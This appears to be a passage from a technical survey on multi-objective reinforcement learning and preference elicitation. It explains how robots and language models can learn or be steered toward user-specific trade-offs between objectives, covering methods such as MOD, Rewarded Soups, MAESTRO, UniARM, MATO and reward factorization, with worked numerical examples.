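From one demonstration, the inferred weights had a cosine similarity of 0.707 with weights chosen by experts. This is only a modest success, because each scenario emphasised one or two of the five objectives, and weighting all five equally would score 0.45 against a preference for one objective alone and 0.63 against an even split between two. Equal weights would score higher still if the experts also gave some weight to the other objectives. Hwang and colleagues note that several similar weightings can produce the same path, which may explain why the weights inferred from demonstrations were the most evenly spread.

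People then saw pairs of runs and judged which suited a scenario better. They picked the run meant for that scenario 55.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The best results from asking people to compare groups of runs were a similarity of 0.935 to the experts' weights and a success rate of 65.0%. Since weights close to the experts' led to only 65%, some of the difficulty probably lies in the policies or in judging the runs, not in inferring the weights.

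Several recent tests with people have used comparisons instead of demonstrations, partly because comparisons take less effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the average rating of physical demand was 3.8 among people who answered questions and 31.7 among a separate group who guided a robot arm by hand. Each group had only 12 people, and demonstrating with a keyboard would presumably be less tiring than guiding an arm.

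In many of these tests, the participants worked towards an assigned preference. Those in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) balanced realism and colour in magazine covers to meet a set goal. *CRED* (2026) scored the rewards inferred from 25 people against preset weights. The human teachers in *LEMUR* (2026) were its own authors, each following a written instruction. Assigned preferences give the experimenter a correct answer to check against, but they don't show whether the method can recover what people themselves want.

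People's choices may also depend on things the objectives leave out. In a study with five volunteers, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) found pairs of robot movements where most people preferred the one with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy. If the four-policy robot looked clumsy at full speed, a user with p = 0.8 might choose B for that reason, and the agent would infer that they care more about saving energy than they do.

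## How can people state or choose the preference themselves?

Asking people what they want involves less guesswork than inferring it from what they do. They can give numerical weights, compare behaviours or describe the preference in words.

### Why weights are hard to state

The effect of a weight depends on the units of its objective. If the robot's designer starts measuring energy saved in units a tenth the size, B's returns change from (8, 6) to (8, 60). A user who asks for equal weights then gets D instead of B, because D scores 50.5 and B scores 34. The user could get B back by putting a weight of about 0.91 on speed.

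Hwang and colleagues' household robot loses 0.01 reward for each step and gains 0.1 for each new location it visits before it sees the object it is looking for. Equal weights on time and exploration therefore make one new location worth ten extra steps, which users can't work out from the names of the objectives.

Equal changes in weight can also have very different effects. In the four-policy example, raising p from 0.40 to 0.70 changes nothing because B is best throughout that range. Raising p from 0.36 to 0.37 crosses the threshold at 4/11, so the robot switches from D to B, which is eight times as fast but saves 40% less energy. At 5/7, the robot switches from B to A, which adds 2 units of speed but reduces the energy saved from 6 units to 1.

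These jumps do little harm if the weights are accurate. At p = 0.36, for example, D is worth 6.76 and B 6.72. But someone whose true p is 0.5 and who enters 0.36 gets 5.5 instead of 7.0, and can't tell that a slightly different p would have given them a better policy.

A neural network can respond just as unevenly to changes in the weights. When Hwang and colleagues raised the weight on house exploration from 0.2 to 0.5, the normalised exploration score rose from 0.34 to 1.00. The same increase for safety raised the safety score only from 0.77 to 0.83 and cut the share of successful searches from 60% to 50%. Users can't correct this drop with the weights because success isn't one of the objectives.

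### Choosing between policies

Users can compare policies instead of giving numbers. The robot first asks, "A or B?" If the user picks A, then p is above 5/7 and A is the best policy. If they pick B, the robot asks, "B or D?", and whichever they pick is the best policy. The robot needs at most two answers and never has to find p.

The order of the questions slightly changes how many are needed. If users are evenly spread over p, starting with "A or B?" takes 1.71 questions on average, and starting with "B or D?" takes 1.64. Starting with "A or D?" always takes two, because B could still be best whichever one the user picks. With two objectives, the policies fall in order along the line from p = 0 to p = 1, so each question can rule out about half of them. Four questions would be enough to choose among the ten treasures in Deep Sea Treasure. With more than two objectives, there is no single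 order to search through.

### Allowing for mistaken answers

People sometimes pick the option they like less, especially when the two are close. The Bradley-Terry model, which Hwang and colleagues use, makes such mistakes less likely as the difference in utility grows:

P(A over B | **w**) = exp(**w** · **V**(A)) / [ exp(**w** · **V**(A)) + exp(**w** · **V**(B)) ].

Suppose the robot assigns equal prior probability to p being 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the user picks A over B. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of that answer given that value of p, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

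| p | Prior | Chance of picking A | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The average p is now 0.717, just above 5/7, so A's expected utility is only slightly higher than B's (7.46 against 7.43), and another question is worthwhile. A second, independent answer of A would raise the probability that p = 0.8 to 0.92. But a person who misjudged A the first time may well do so again for the same reason, so the robot would learn less from repeating the question than from an independent answer.

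The model also depends on the units of the returns. If every return were ten times larger, the same formula would imply that the user almost never makes a mistake, and a single answer would nearly rule out p = 0.5. A system therefore has to estimate how reliable its users are, or at least choose the reward scale with this in mind.

### How many comparisons does it take?

In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) prove that a number of comparisons proportional to k log(k/ε) is enough for k objectives, where ε is the smallest difference in utility that the user notices. The result requires a known model of the environment and an option to do nothing, which earns zero on every objective.

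Their method measures how much better one policy is than another by finding what chance of getting the better one is worth as much to the user as getting the other for certain. Suppose the user's p is 0.6, so A is worth 6.4 and D 4.6. After learning that the user prefers A to D, the agent asks whether they would rather have D for certain or a 50% chance of A and otherwise nothing. They choose D. At a 75% chance of A they choose the gamble, and the agent keeps halving the interval until the user finds the two options equally good, at about 72%. D's utility is therefore about 0.72 times A's (0.72 · 6.4 ≈ 4.6), and since the agent knows both policies' returns, it can solve for p. With more objectives, it adds policies whose returns point in new directions and repeats the search for each.

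For this user, the search takes six questions, including the first, when two would have been enough to select B. But the agent doesn't need a short list of policies. It recovers the weights, which it can give to a preference-conditioned network or use to plan a new policy. The agent can also reuse much of the preparation across users.

The guarantee on quality is weaker than one might expect from the number of questions. In the better of two versions, the bound on lost utility is proportional to k^(13/6) · ε^(1/3), where k is the number of objectives and ε is the smallest difference a user notices. Halving this bound requires a user who notices differences one-eighth as large, and going from two objectives to five makes it about seven times larger. Shao and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on ε can be improved. They also assume that users never make a mistake when the difference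 exceeds ε. Under the Bradley-Terry model, users sometimes err even then, and one wrong answer can make the search discard the half of the interval that contains the right value.

Users also need to understand the policies they are comparing. A policy is a rule for every state, so nobody can read it, and watching a single run can mislead users. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. Someone shown one random drive would usually miss the risk of a three-hour trip.

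They therefore represent each policy by at most k + 1 possible runs, weighted so that their average return exactly matches the policy's. With five objectives, this gives up to six runs per policy, or twelve per question. The algorithm builds the runs one step at a time and reduces the set to k + 1 after each step, because listing every possible run would take far too long. A small random sample would be simpler but could leave out rare crashes, which may be all a safety-conscious user cares about.

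### Pairs or rankings?

*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) compares ways of asking people to choose from a finished set. The system models a person's utility with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every option. It uses these to pick the next option to show. It assumes that more of each objective is better but doesn't require utility to be linear.

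In the pairwise version, the user compares the current favourite with a new option. In the ranking version, they insert the new option into an ordered list, and in the clustering version they pick a favourite and sort the rest into groups. With simulated users and five objectives, ranking and clustering found better options than pairwise comparison after the same number of queries, especially when answers were noisy.

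The advantage seen in simulation disappeared when people answered the questions. Zintgraf and colleagues collected 50 responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where participants chose among job offers that differed in salary, days working from home and length of probation. In one minute per question type, participants answered about 15 pairwise questions but 8 to 10 of the others, and all three methods reached similar utility. The simulation had counted queries rather than time, and a ranking query takes a person longer. Participants most often named ranking as their favourite, although they found it slightly more effort and more often felt understood by the pairwise version.

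The participants followed a written description of someone else's preferences, but two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used their own. They chose among 75 ways of controlling traffic in a busy area, with 11 objectives for delays and queues. Both preferred ranking to pairwise comparison and needed about half as many queries with it (8 and 12, compared with 22 and 20). They chose the same option by ranking but different options by pairwise comparison, so at least one expert's choice depended on the type of question.

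### Three ways to instruct one robot

People can set the weights in Hwang and colleagues' system, Promptable Behaviors, by giving demonstrations, comparing runs or describing what they want in words. The navigation policy stays the same in each case. The robot works from camera images, and its five objectives are saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. It trained for 130 million steps in 10,000 houses, with new random weights in each episode, and Hwang and colleagues tested it in 67 unseen houses.

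Giving one objective four times the weight of each of the others raised that objective's score in every case. Policies trained separately for each emphasis were less reliable. The one trained to explore covered far more ground than the shared policy but found the object in only 20% of episodes, while the shared policy found it in 68%.

People can choose between two runs, or between two groups of runs, where the runs within each group reflect similar weights. Each choice between groups rules out a region of possible weights. People can also state their preference in words. ChatGPT then receives their request with a description of the task and returns five weights.

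The table compares the channels across five scenarios on the two measures used for demonstrations: similarity to the experts' weights, and how often the five participants matched a run to its scenario.

| Channel | Effort | What the person must understand | Similarity | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Control the robot once | How to do the task well | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| Single runs | Watch 100 runs, give 50 answers | Which run suits them | 0.358 | 55.2% |
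| Groups of two | Watch 100 runs, give 25 answers | What the runs in a group share | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| Groups of five | Watch 100 runs, give 10 answers | What the runs in a group share | 0.862 | 58.8% |
| Language | Write a request | How to describe the priority | 0.614 | 60.0% |

Comparing groups of runs made much better use of the same 100 runs than comparing single runs. Single-run comparisons needed 500 answers (1,000 runs) to reach a similarity of 0.897, and with 50 answers (100 runs) they did worse than equal weights. By Hwang and colleagues' index, the inferred weights were as concentrated as if one objective had all the weight, which suggests that the method often put all the weight on the wrong objective.

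Hwang and colleagues say that group comparison was 17.8% more effective than pairwise comparison in the human study, a relative gain from 55.2% to 65.0%. Even with 100 judgements per method, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. Their theorem also offers limited support for the winning method. It caps the chance of ruling out the wrong region at 5% for groups of five, but the same formula gives a cap of 22% for groups of two.

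Stating a preference in language takes the least effort, and participants responded well to the resulting weights despite their low similarity. Asking ChatGPT to reason first raised similarity from 0.530 to 0.614, but adding six worked examples to that prompt lowered it to 0.482. Errors in the examples may have caused the drop. In the prompt that Hwang and colleagues print, safety is the fourth objective, but two examples about safety put the large weight on the fifth, inspecting objects. One of these examples concerns a sleeping child, much like the night-time test scenario.

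A user who writes a sentence can't easily detect such an error unless the system shows what the robot will do. We also can't fully determine which channel is best from the similarity scores, because they are calculated against weights that experts stated directly. Those weights are taken as correct, but experts may find the units as confusing as anyone else does.

### When neither option is better

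Hwang and colleagues let people skip a comparison if they can't tell which run is better. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that being unable to choose can be informative. They offer four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better on a different objective.

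Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model so that "incomparable" becomes more likely when the differences between two options vary widely across objectives. A is 2 units faster than B but saves 5 units less energy, so with typical settings the model predicts that most people would call them incomparable. The system can use such answers to learn what the separate objectives are. However, fitting this model is harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the behaviour they require has a convex loss, so training may settle on a poor solution.

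This fourth answer is less useful for selecting a policy. A, B and D all involve trade-offs, and a user who called every pair incomparable would tell the robot nothing about p, so they have to choose at some point.

Mu and colleagues learn rewards from comparisons by giving a person a weight vector and asking which of two clips is better under those weights. The answers therefore contain no information about the person's own preference, and the person still has to understand numerical weights, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

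### Do the answers hold once people see the behaviour?

Someone may choose B over D from a description and then find the robot alarmingly fast. Zintgraf and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's numerical ratings changed with their moods, but their comparisons were more consistent over time. They show people only achievable options, because impossible ones could create unrealistic expectations. Their interface lets users reorder earlier choices, and the model keeps both answers when two conflict.

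People can make consistent comparisons and still be dissatisfied with the result, though. The Amsterdam experts chose from simulated outcomes, and Hwang and colleagues assume that preferences stay constant. A direct test would be to have people choose a policy, live with its behaviour for a while, and then choose again from the same options plus the neighbouring policies. The two-phase design makes this easy, since a user who finds B too fast can switch to D without retraining.

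## Does the design work for language models?

A chatbot could offer its users the same kind of choice as the robot does, since some people want thorough answers and others want cautious or funny ones. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). Each objective is usually a reward model that scores the finished reply for a quality such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The policy family is either a set of fine-tuned models or one model that takes the preference as an input.

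Training usually includes a penalty that the robot didn't have. A language model trained only to raise a reward model's score can drift into odd text that exploits the scorer's flaws. Developers therefore penalise it for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is normally the model before this stage of training. For a prompt x and a reply y, they maximise

E[ **w** · **r**(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

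where KL measures how far the two models' probabilities differ and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Which Preferences to Train On?* gives the best policy for this objective:

π\*_**w**(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( **w** · **r**(x, y) / β ).

As in Q-Pensieve, the best behaviour therefore changes smoothly with the weights. Suppose a risky question has three possible replies, whose (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores match those of the robot's policies A, B and D. A detailed answer scores (10, 1), a careful answer (8, 6) and a refusal (1, 10). If the reference model finds all three equally likely and β is 1, the best policy for equal weights gives the careful answer 69% of the time and each of the others 15%.

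### Combining specialist models

Training a separate model for every weighting is too expensive, so several methods train one specialist per objective and combine them on request. Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD, 2024) runs all the specialists together and multiplies their probabilities for the next token:

π(y_t) ∝ π₁(y_t)^w₁ · π₂(y_t)^w₂ · …

If each specialist is optimal for its own objective, multiplying their probabilities for whole replies gives exactly the best policy above, because the exponents add up to **w** · **r** / β. In the example, the helpfulness specialist gives the careful answer 12% of the time and the harmlessness specialist 2%. Their product gives it 69% of the time, as the best policy does. Averaging the two probabilities would give only 7%.

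MOD only approximates this result. It combines the specialists' probabilities one token at a time and rescales them at each step, which can favour an opening that leads to poor replies. The compromise also depends on the specialists' small probabilities being accurate. If β were 0.1, for example, the helpfulness specialist should give the careful answer about twice in a billion replies. Training would almost never sample that answer, so nothing would correct its probability.

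Rewarded Soups (2023) is cheaper to run because it averages the specialists' parameters, the numbers inside each network, to make a single model:

θ(**w**) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

Averaging the specialists' parameters gives the same result as MOD if the logits (the scores for each token before conversion to probabilities) change linearly with the parameters. That is roughly true when the specialists start from the same model and fine-tuning changes it only slightly. With larger changes, the averaged model can behave unlike any of the specialists. Suppose a network multiplies two parameters to produce its output. Specialists with parameters (3, 1) and (1, 3) both output 3, but their average, (2, 2), outputs 4.

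In *UniARM*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) compared parameter averaging with MOD on a safety dataset, using 7-billion-parameter models. Parameter averaging, the approximation that needs less compute, had a much lower average utility than MOD (1.61 versus 2.36).

Bone Soups (2025) also averages parameters, but it trains its specialists on mixtures of objectives, such as 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, and the reverse. In the four-policy example, specialists trained at p = 0.7 and p = 0.3 would learn B and D, whereas Rewarded Soups would learn A and D. Training on mixtures can teach a compromise that extreme specialists never learn. However, a user with p = 0.9 lies outside the range of these two specialists, so matching that preference would mean adding 150% of the p = 0.7 specialist and subtracting 50% of the other.

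### One model that reads the preference

The third mechanism is the language-model version of the preference-conditioned policy. *Which Preferences to Train On?* puts the weights in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. During training, the weights vary from prompt to prompt and the model learns to maximise the matching weighted reward, so it is trained directly on compromises between the objectives.

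| Mechanism | Models to train | Models to run | Reaches the optimum if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix predictions (MOD) | One per objective | One per objective | The specialists are optimal and rescaling at each token does no harm |
| Average parameters (Rewarded Soups) | One per objective | One | The above holds and logits change linearly with parameters |
| Condition on the preference | One | One | One network can represent the best policy for every weighting, and training finds it |

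Conditioning can also fail. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reimplements MO-ODPO, an earlier method that also puts the preference weights in the prompt, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Changing these weights barely changed the replies, even after extra training. The original MO-ODPO work used a larger model, updated all its parameters, and reported a wide range of trade-offs, so the result may depend on how readily the starting model responds to such instructions.

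### Training on the preferences a model serves worst

Most conditioned models train on weightings drawn from a fixed distribution, and a good average can hide poor results for a few users. Suppose 10% of users have preferences that are hard to serve, and a change to the model lowers utility by 1 for them but raises it by 1 for everyone else. Average utility rises by 0.8, so training favours the change.

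The method in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, called MAESTRO, moves the training distribution towards preferences with low scores. It solves

max over θ, min over **α** of E[ **w** · **J**(π_θ, **w**) ], with **w** drawn from Dirichlet(**α**),

where **J** is the vector of average rewards that the model earns when it receives **w**. The vector **α** has one entry for each objective. Large, equal entries make balanced weightings more common, small ones make lopsided weightings more common, and raising one entry shifts the draws towards its objective.

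In each round, the model writes eight replies under weightings from the current distribution. MAESTRO grades each reply by how it compares with the other seven on each objective, which stops an objective with large units from dominating. It then combines the grades using the reply's own weights to get a score R, and updates each entry of **α**:

g_i = average of (R − R̄)(log w_i − E[log w_i]),

α_i ← α_i · exp(−η g_i),

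where R̄ is the average score and η sets the step size. If weightings that favour harmlessness score below average, g is negative for harmlessness, so its α rises and the model practises those weightings more. The model then trains on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution.

A preference can score low even when more training wouldn't help, and Worst Case Policy Iteration had the same weakness. A model that follows the preference weights perfectly should rank highest on harmlessness when harmlessness has all the weight, and around the middle on both objectives when the weights are equal. Balanced preferences will therefore tend to score worst, even if the model's replies for them are already as good as possible.

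To test the adversarial choice, the researchers trained the same model with three fixed distributions: uniform, one favouring balanced weightings and one favouring lopsided ones. The one favouring balanced weightings was the best of the three for harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for humour against helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs, with a modest gain on the first pair and a much larger one on the second. The researchers present this comparison as plotted fronts without scores, so we can't tell from it how much average utility the adversary adds over uniform sampling.

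The comparison with other methods does include scores. All the methods started from Llama 2 7B, and the results are averages over five training runs. "Worst" is the lowest utility across 11 weightings.

| Method | Harmless–helpful, average | Worst | Humour–helpful, average | Worst | Summary–faithful, average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.33 | −0.27 |
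| Bone Soups | 1.12 | 0.41 | 1.23 | 0.67 | 0.65 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.33 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.67 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.60 | −0.28 |

Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt instead of preference weights, and Panacea builds the preference weights into the network's layers. MAESTRO clearly led on both conversation tasks, particularly for the worst-served preference. On summarisation, it came third for average utility and fourth for the worst-served preference. The two summarisation objectives barely conflict, so there was little trade-off to learn.

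MAESTRO also took the least compute to train for the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness, at 9 GPU-hours. The other methods in the table took 18 to 20, and training a separate model for each of the 11 weightings took 102. In the plots, MAESTRO matched or exceeded these separate models. A shared model can't beat separate models that are each optimal for their weighting, so these were probably under-trained or kept closer to the reference model.

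The comparison may be unfair to Bone Soups, the strongest competitor on the conversation tasks. The researchers left out its extrapolation step because the released code tunes that step on data that overlaps with the training set. Without that step, specialists trained at 70/30 and 30/70 can't fully serve users with more extreme preferences. The omission may also help explain why Bone Soups did so badly with specialists trained at 60/40, the ratio its own paper recommends.

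MAESTRO kept its lead when new reward models graded the same replies, while Rewards-in-Context's performance dropped sharply. In another test, the researchers took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the prompt, asking it to trade humour against helpfulness. They then did the reverse. The replies covered a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's replies to the same prompts. But both pairs include helpfulness, so a model could cover part of that range by adjusting helpfulness alone. The humour scorer makes this easier because it tends to favour short, casual replies over long explanations.

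### Guiding a frozen model

A developer may not want to fine-tune a large model at all. Instead, a smaller model can adjust its choice of each token. Xie and colleagues' method, UniARM, trains an autoregressive reward model, which is a language model whose log-probabilities serve as rewards. If π_base is the frozen model and π_θ the reward model, the next token follows

π(y_t) ∝ π_base(y_t) · π_θ(y_t | **w**)^(1/β).

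This resembles MOD, except that one of the two models never changes and the other encodes the user's preference. Of two earlier methods, GenARM needs a separate reward model for each objective, and PARM uses one reward model with separate parameters for each objective. UniARM shares all its parameters between objectives. It converts a short description of each objective into a vector, averages these vectors using the user's weights, and uses the average to scale and shift the network's internal features.

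Xie and colleagues tested the methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and on a second task that added humour. The table shows average utility.

| Method | 7B guides 7B, two objectives | 7B guides 65B, two objectives | 7B guides 13B, three objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 1.78 | 1.99 | 1.07 |
| PARM | 2.75 | 3.52 | 1.21 |
| UniARM | 3.58 | 3.76 | 1.34 |

A 7-billion-parameter reward model can guide a frozen model about nine times its size. On the three-objective task, UniARM took 8.7 seconds to produce 128 tokens, the same as PARM and less than half GenARM's 18.6 seconds. Part of UniARM's advantage over PARM comes from an extra training loss that trains it to identify the better reply overall under the user's weights. Without that loss, its average utility in the first column was 3.23, so the loss accounts for about two-fifths of the gain.

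Open reward models, not people, scored these replies. The same models had labelled the training pairs, so UniARM could have scored higher by learning the models' quirks, as Rewards-in-Context seems to have done.

### Using prompts instead of reward models

New objectives still require UniARM to have labelled examples. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, remove this requirement by using the frozen model's own response to instructions. If c_k is an instruction such as "use concise language", the reward for a token is

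R_k(y_t) = β log [ π_base(y_t | c_k) / π_base(y_t) ].

A token gets a high reward if the instruction makes it more likely. MATO then multiplies together the model's predictions under the separate instructions, as MOD does with its specialists' predictions. It also multiplies the result by the model's prediction under a prompt that contains all the instructions and weights. Before choosing each token, MATO runs 80 small optimisation steps that strengthen the combined effect.

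MATO also changes the weights as it writes. If R_k is the total reward for objective k so far, the new weight is

w_k\* ∝ w_k · exp(−R_k / τ).

With equal starting weights, τ = 1 and totals of 2 and 1, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73, so the objective with the lower total gets more weight. This balancing can work against users who want an unbalanced reply. If a user asks for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the first objective's total is 3 higher than the second's, the weights become 0.31 and 0.69. A larger τ keeps the weights closer to the user's request.

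In the main test, each of 945 questions came with four equally weighted preferences. GPT-4o graded every reply from 1 to 5 on each preference. The table shows the share of replies that scored at least 3 on all four. OPAD is an earlier method that also adjusts the model's predictions without training.

| Model | No preferences given | Preferences in the prompt | OPAD | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
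| Qwen3-0.6B | 14% | 19% | 25% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 66% | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 70% | 74% | 75% |

For the two larger models, stating the preferences in the prompt accounted for most of the improvement. MATO's one-point lead over OPAD on Qwen3-8B amounts to about nine questions, which could easily be chance. Luo and colleagues found the same relative performance with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, so the overall pattern is less likely to be due to a quirk of GPT-4o.

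This test used equal weights, so it doesn't show whether MATO can follow unequal ones. A separate test varied the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2 and used two reward models to score the replies. MATO produced a better Pareto front than the other training-free methods. The trained methods responded more smoothly to changes in the weights, but their replies generally scored lower.

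MATO moves much of the computation from training to test time. It took 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for Rewards-in-Context, so a 300-token reply would take 48 seconds instead of 15. Processing the separate instructions in parallel reduced MATO's time to 0.12–0.15 seconds per token.

UniARM and MATO both combine the objectives as a weighted sum. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead treat each objective as a player that offers the model incentives, which are deducted from that player's own utility. They prove that the resulting policy still maximises the user's weighted sum, minus two penalties for moving away from the base model. The game therefore affects how far the policy moves from the base model, but leaves the weighted sum unchanged.

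### Learning objectives from many raters

All of these methods require someone to name the objectives and supply the weights. A new user may care about something that isn't on the list, such as formality. Training one reward model on everyone's choices would only produce another compromise.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, instead learn the objectives from many raters' choices. Person h's reward for a reply is

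r_h(x, y) = **φ**(x, y) · **w**_h,

where **φ** is a vector of learned features that everyone shares, and **w**_h holds that person's weights, which can be negative. The chance that this person prefers one reply to another follows the Bradley-Terry model.

In the learning phase, the method jointly fits the features and all the raters' weights, using comparisons labelled with an anonymous rater ID. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, in which every local minimum is also a global one, and it can work with a few answers.

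*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) independently proposed almost the same design. *LoRe* doesn't allow negative weights, so its features must include opposites such as length and brevity.

To serve new people, the system needs many raters in the learning phase, and extra answers from the same raters can't fully make up for having too few. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error across the whole population. With m raters who each answer n questions, the main term is proportional to

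√( (V_within / n + V_between) / m ),

where V_within measures how much the error varies between one person's answers, and V_between how much it varies between people. If both equal 1, 1,000 answers give a value of 0.32 with ten raters, 0.10 with a hundred and 0.04 with a thousand. Taken literally, the formula favours asking each rater a single question. But one answer reveals very little about a rater's own weights, so learning the features probably requires several answers from each.

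### How many answers does a new person have to give?

Barreto and colleagues tested their method on 500 new simulated users. They defined 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length and number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each feature. The method had to learn its own features from other simulated users' choices. After 10 comparisons from a new user, it predicted their other choices correctly about 70% of the time, and 30 comparisons were enough for it to adapt well. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same 10 comparisons in their prompts, did no better than guessing.

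Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each new user's answers barely helped. The features therefore need to come from training that distinguishes between raters. Training a reward model on pooled choices does little to preserve a feature that half the raters like and the other half dislike.

These users were unusually easy to model, because their choices followed a fixed weighted sum and contained no mistakes. In a second test, Barreto and colleagues used publicly available reward models as users. They trained on all but one and adapted to the last with 50 comparisons. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. The reward models were trained on real people's choices, but each reflects the average preferences of a group. The researchers also removed the examples on which nearly all the reward models agreed, which makes personalisation look more useful than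 it would be on ordinary questions.

Shenfeld and colleagues reduce the number of questions by choosing each one according to the answers so far. They look for two replies whose feature difference **d** has the largest value of

**d**ᵀ H⁻¹ **d**,

where the matrix H records how much the earlier answers have revealed about each combination of features. If those answers already show how much detail someone wants, the next pair might differ in tone. With language models playing the users, five answers were enough to beat a standard reward model. They estimate that 10 to 20 questions are enough to find a person's weights.

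The evaluation also included real people. After each person had given about ten answers, replies adapted to that person won 67% of comparisons against GPT-4o's default replies. This is stronger evidence than a simulated user's score, but the adapted replies may have won because of changes that most people like, such as a clearer layout. Showing participants replies adapted to someone else would reveal how much of the gain came from adapting to the individual.

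### Following the weights or pleasing the person

MAESTRO, UniARM and MATO start from given weights, so their tests measure whether replies change in line with those weights. Tests of learned features mostly measure whether a system can predict which of two existing replies a person would choose. For this second kind of test, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) divides each user's comparisons into one set for inferring the preference and another for applying it, so the system can't succeed by memorising answers.

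A system could pass both kinds of test by predicting choices between existing replies, yet be unable to write better ones. Bose and colleagues point out that the people in a recorded dataset aren't available to judge new text. Researchers often use a language model as the judge instead, but such judges tend to reflect the most common tastes, so they can give a reply a lower score because it suits a user with unusual tastes.

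Barreto and colleagues came closer to testing the whole process by generating 40 replies to each prompt and using the adapted reward model to choose one. Simulated users preferred its choices to those of the standard reward model, and the advantage grew with the number of replies to choose from. But this method can't help if none of the replies suits the person.

They suggest passing the fitted weights to a policy that can act on any weighting. For language models, a steerable model would have to train on the learned features themselves, over the range of weights that real people turn out to have. MAESTRO and MATO could not be used as they are, because Barreto and colleagues' learned features have no names and can have negative weights. MAESTRO trains on non-negative weights for named objectives, and MATO needs each objective in words.

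## What if a person's preference is not a weighting of the known objectives?

In the four-policy example, policy C returns 4 units of speed and 7 of energy saved. An agent that serves only linear preferences can discard C, because no weighting of the two objectives selects it. But suppose a user needs at least 3 units of speed and 7 of energy saved on every run. Only C meets both requirements, since A and B save too little energy and D is too slow.

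### Minimums, averages and single runs

*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) points out that a minimum on each objective is a non-linear utility. This user's utility is 1 if the return meets both minimums and 0 otherwise, so extra speed can't make up for saving 6 units instead of 7.

Mixing B and D cannot replace C for this user, even though the mixture does better on average. If the robot picks B with probability 3/7 and D with probability 4/7 before each run, its average return is (4, 8.29), which is as fast as C and saves more energy. But every run of B saves only 6 units and every run of D reaches a speed of only 1, so no run satisfies the user.

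Whether the mixture is acceptable depends on when we apply the utility function. Let **G** be the return vector of one run and u the utility function:

utility of the average return = u(E[**G**]),

average utility of the return = E[u(**G**)].

The mixture scores 1 on the utility of the average return, which researchers call scalarised expected returns (SER), and 0 on the average utility of the return, which they call expected scalarised returns (ESR). C scores 1 on both. The two criteria are equal for a linear utility because averaging the weighted sums gives the same result as taking the weighted sum of the averages.

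*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends averaging the results first and then computing their utility when people care about results over many runs. When each run matters by itself, it recommends computing the utility of each run and then averaging. A company that processes thousands of videos a day can judge its servers by average power use and speed. A patient choosing a treatment gets only one outcome, as *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) notes, and has little use for the average over other patients.

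The two criteria can lead to different choices, and both can differ from the choice under every linear weighting. *AETDICE* gives an example with three actions and the utility log x₁ + log x₂, which favours balanced returns. The utilities published in the paper are consistent with returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) for the three actions.

| Behaviour | Average return | Utility of the average | Average utility |
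|---|---|---|---|
| Always (9, 1) or always (1, 9) | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | log 9 | log 9 |
| Always (4, 4) | (4, 4) | log 16 | log 16 |
| Coin toss between the extremes | (5, 5) | log 25 | log 9 |

(4, 4) is never the best choice under linear weights, because one of the extremes is always worth at least 5. But it is the best choice if we compute the utility of each outcome and then average, while the coin toss is best if we average the outcomes first and then compute the utility.

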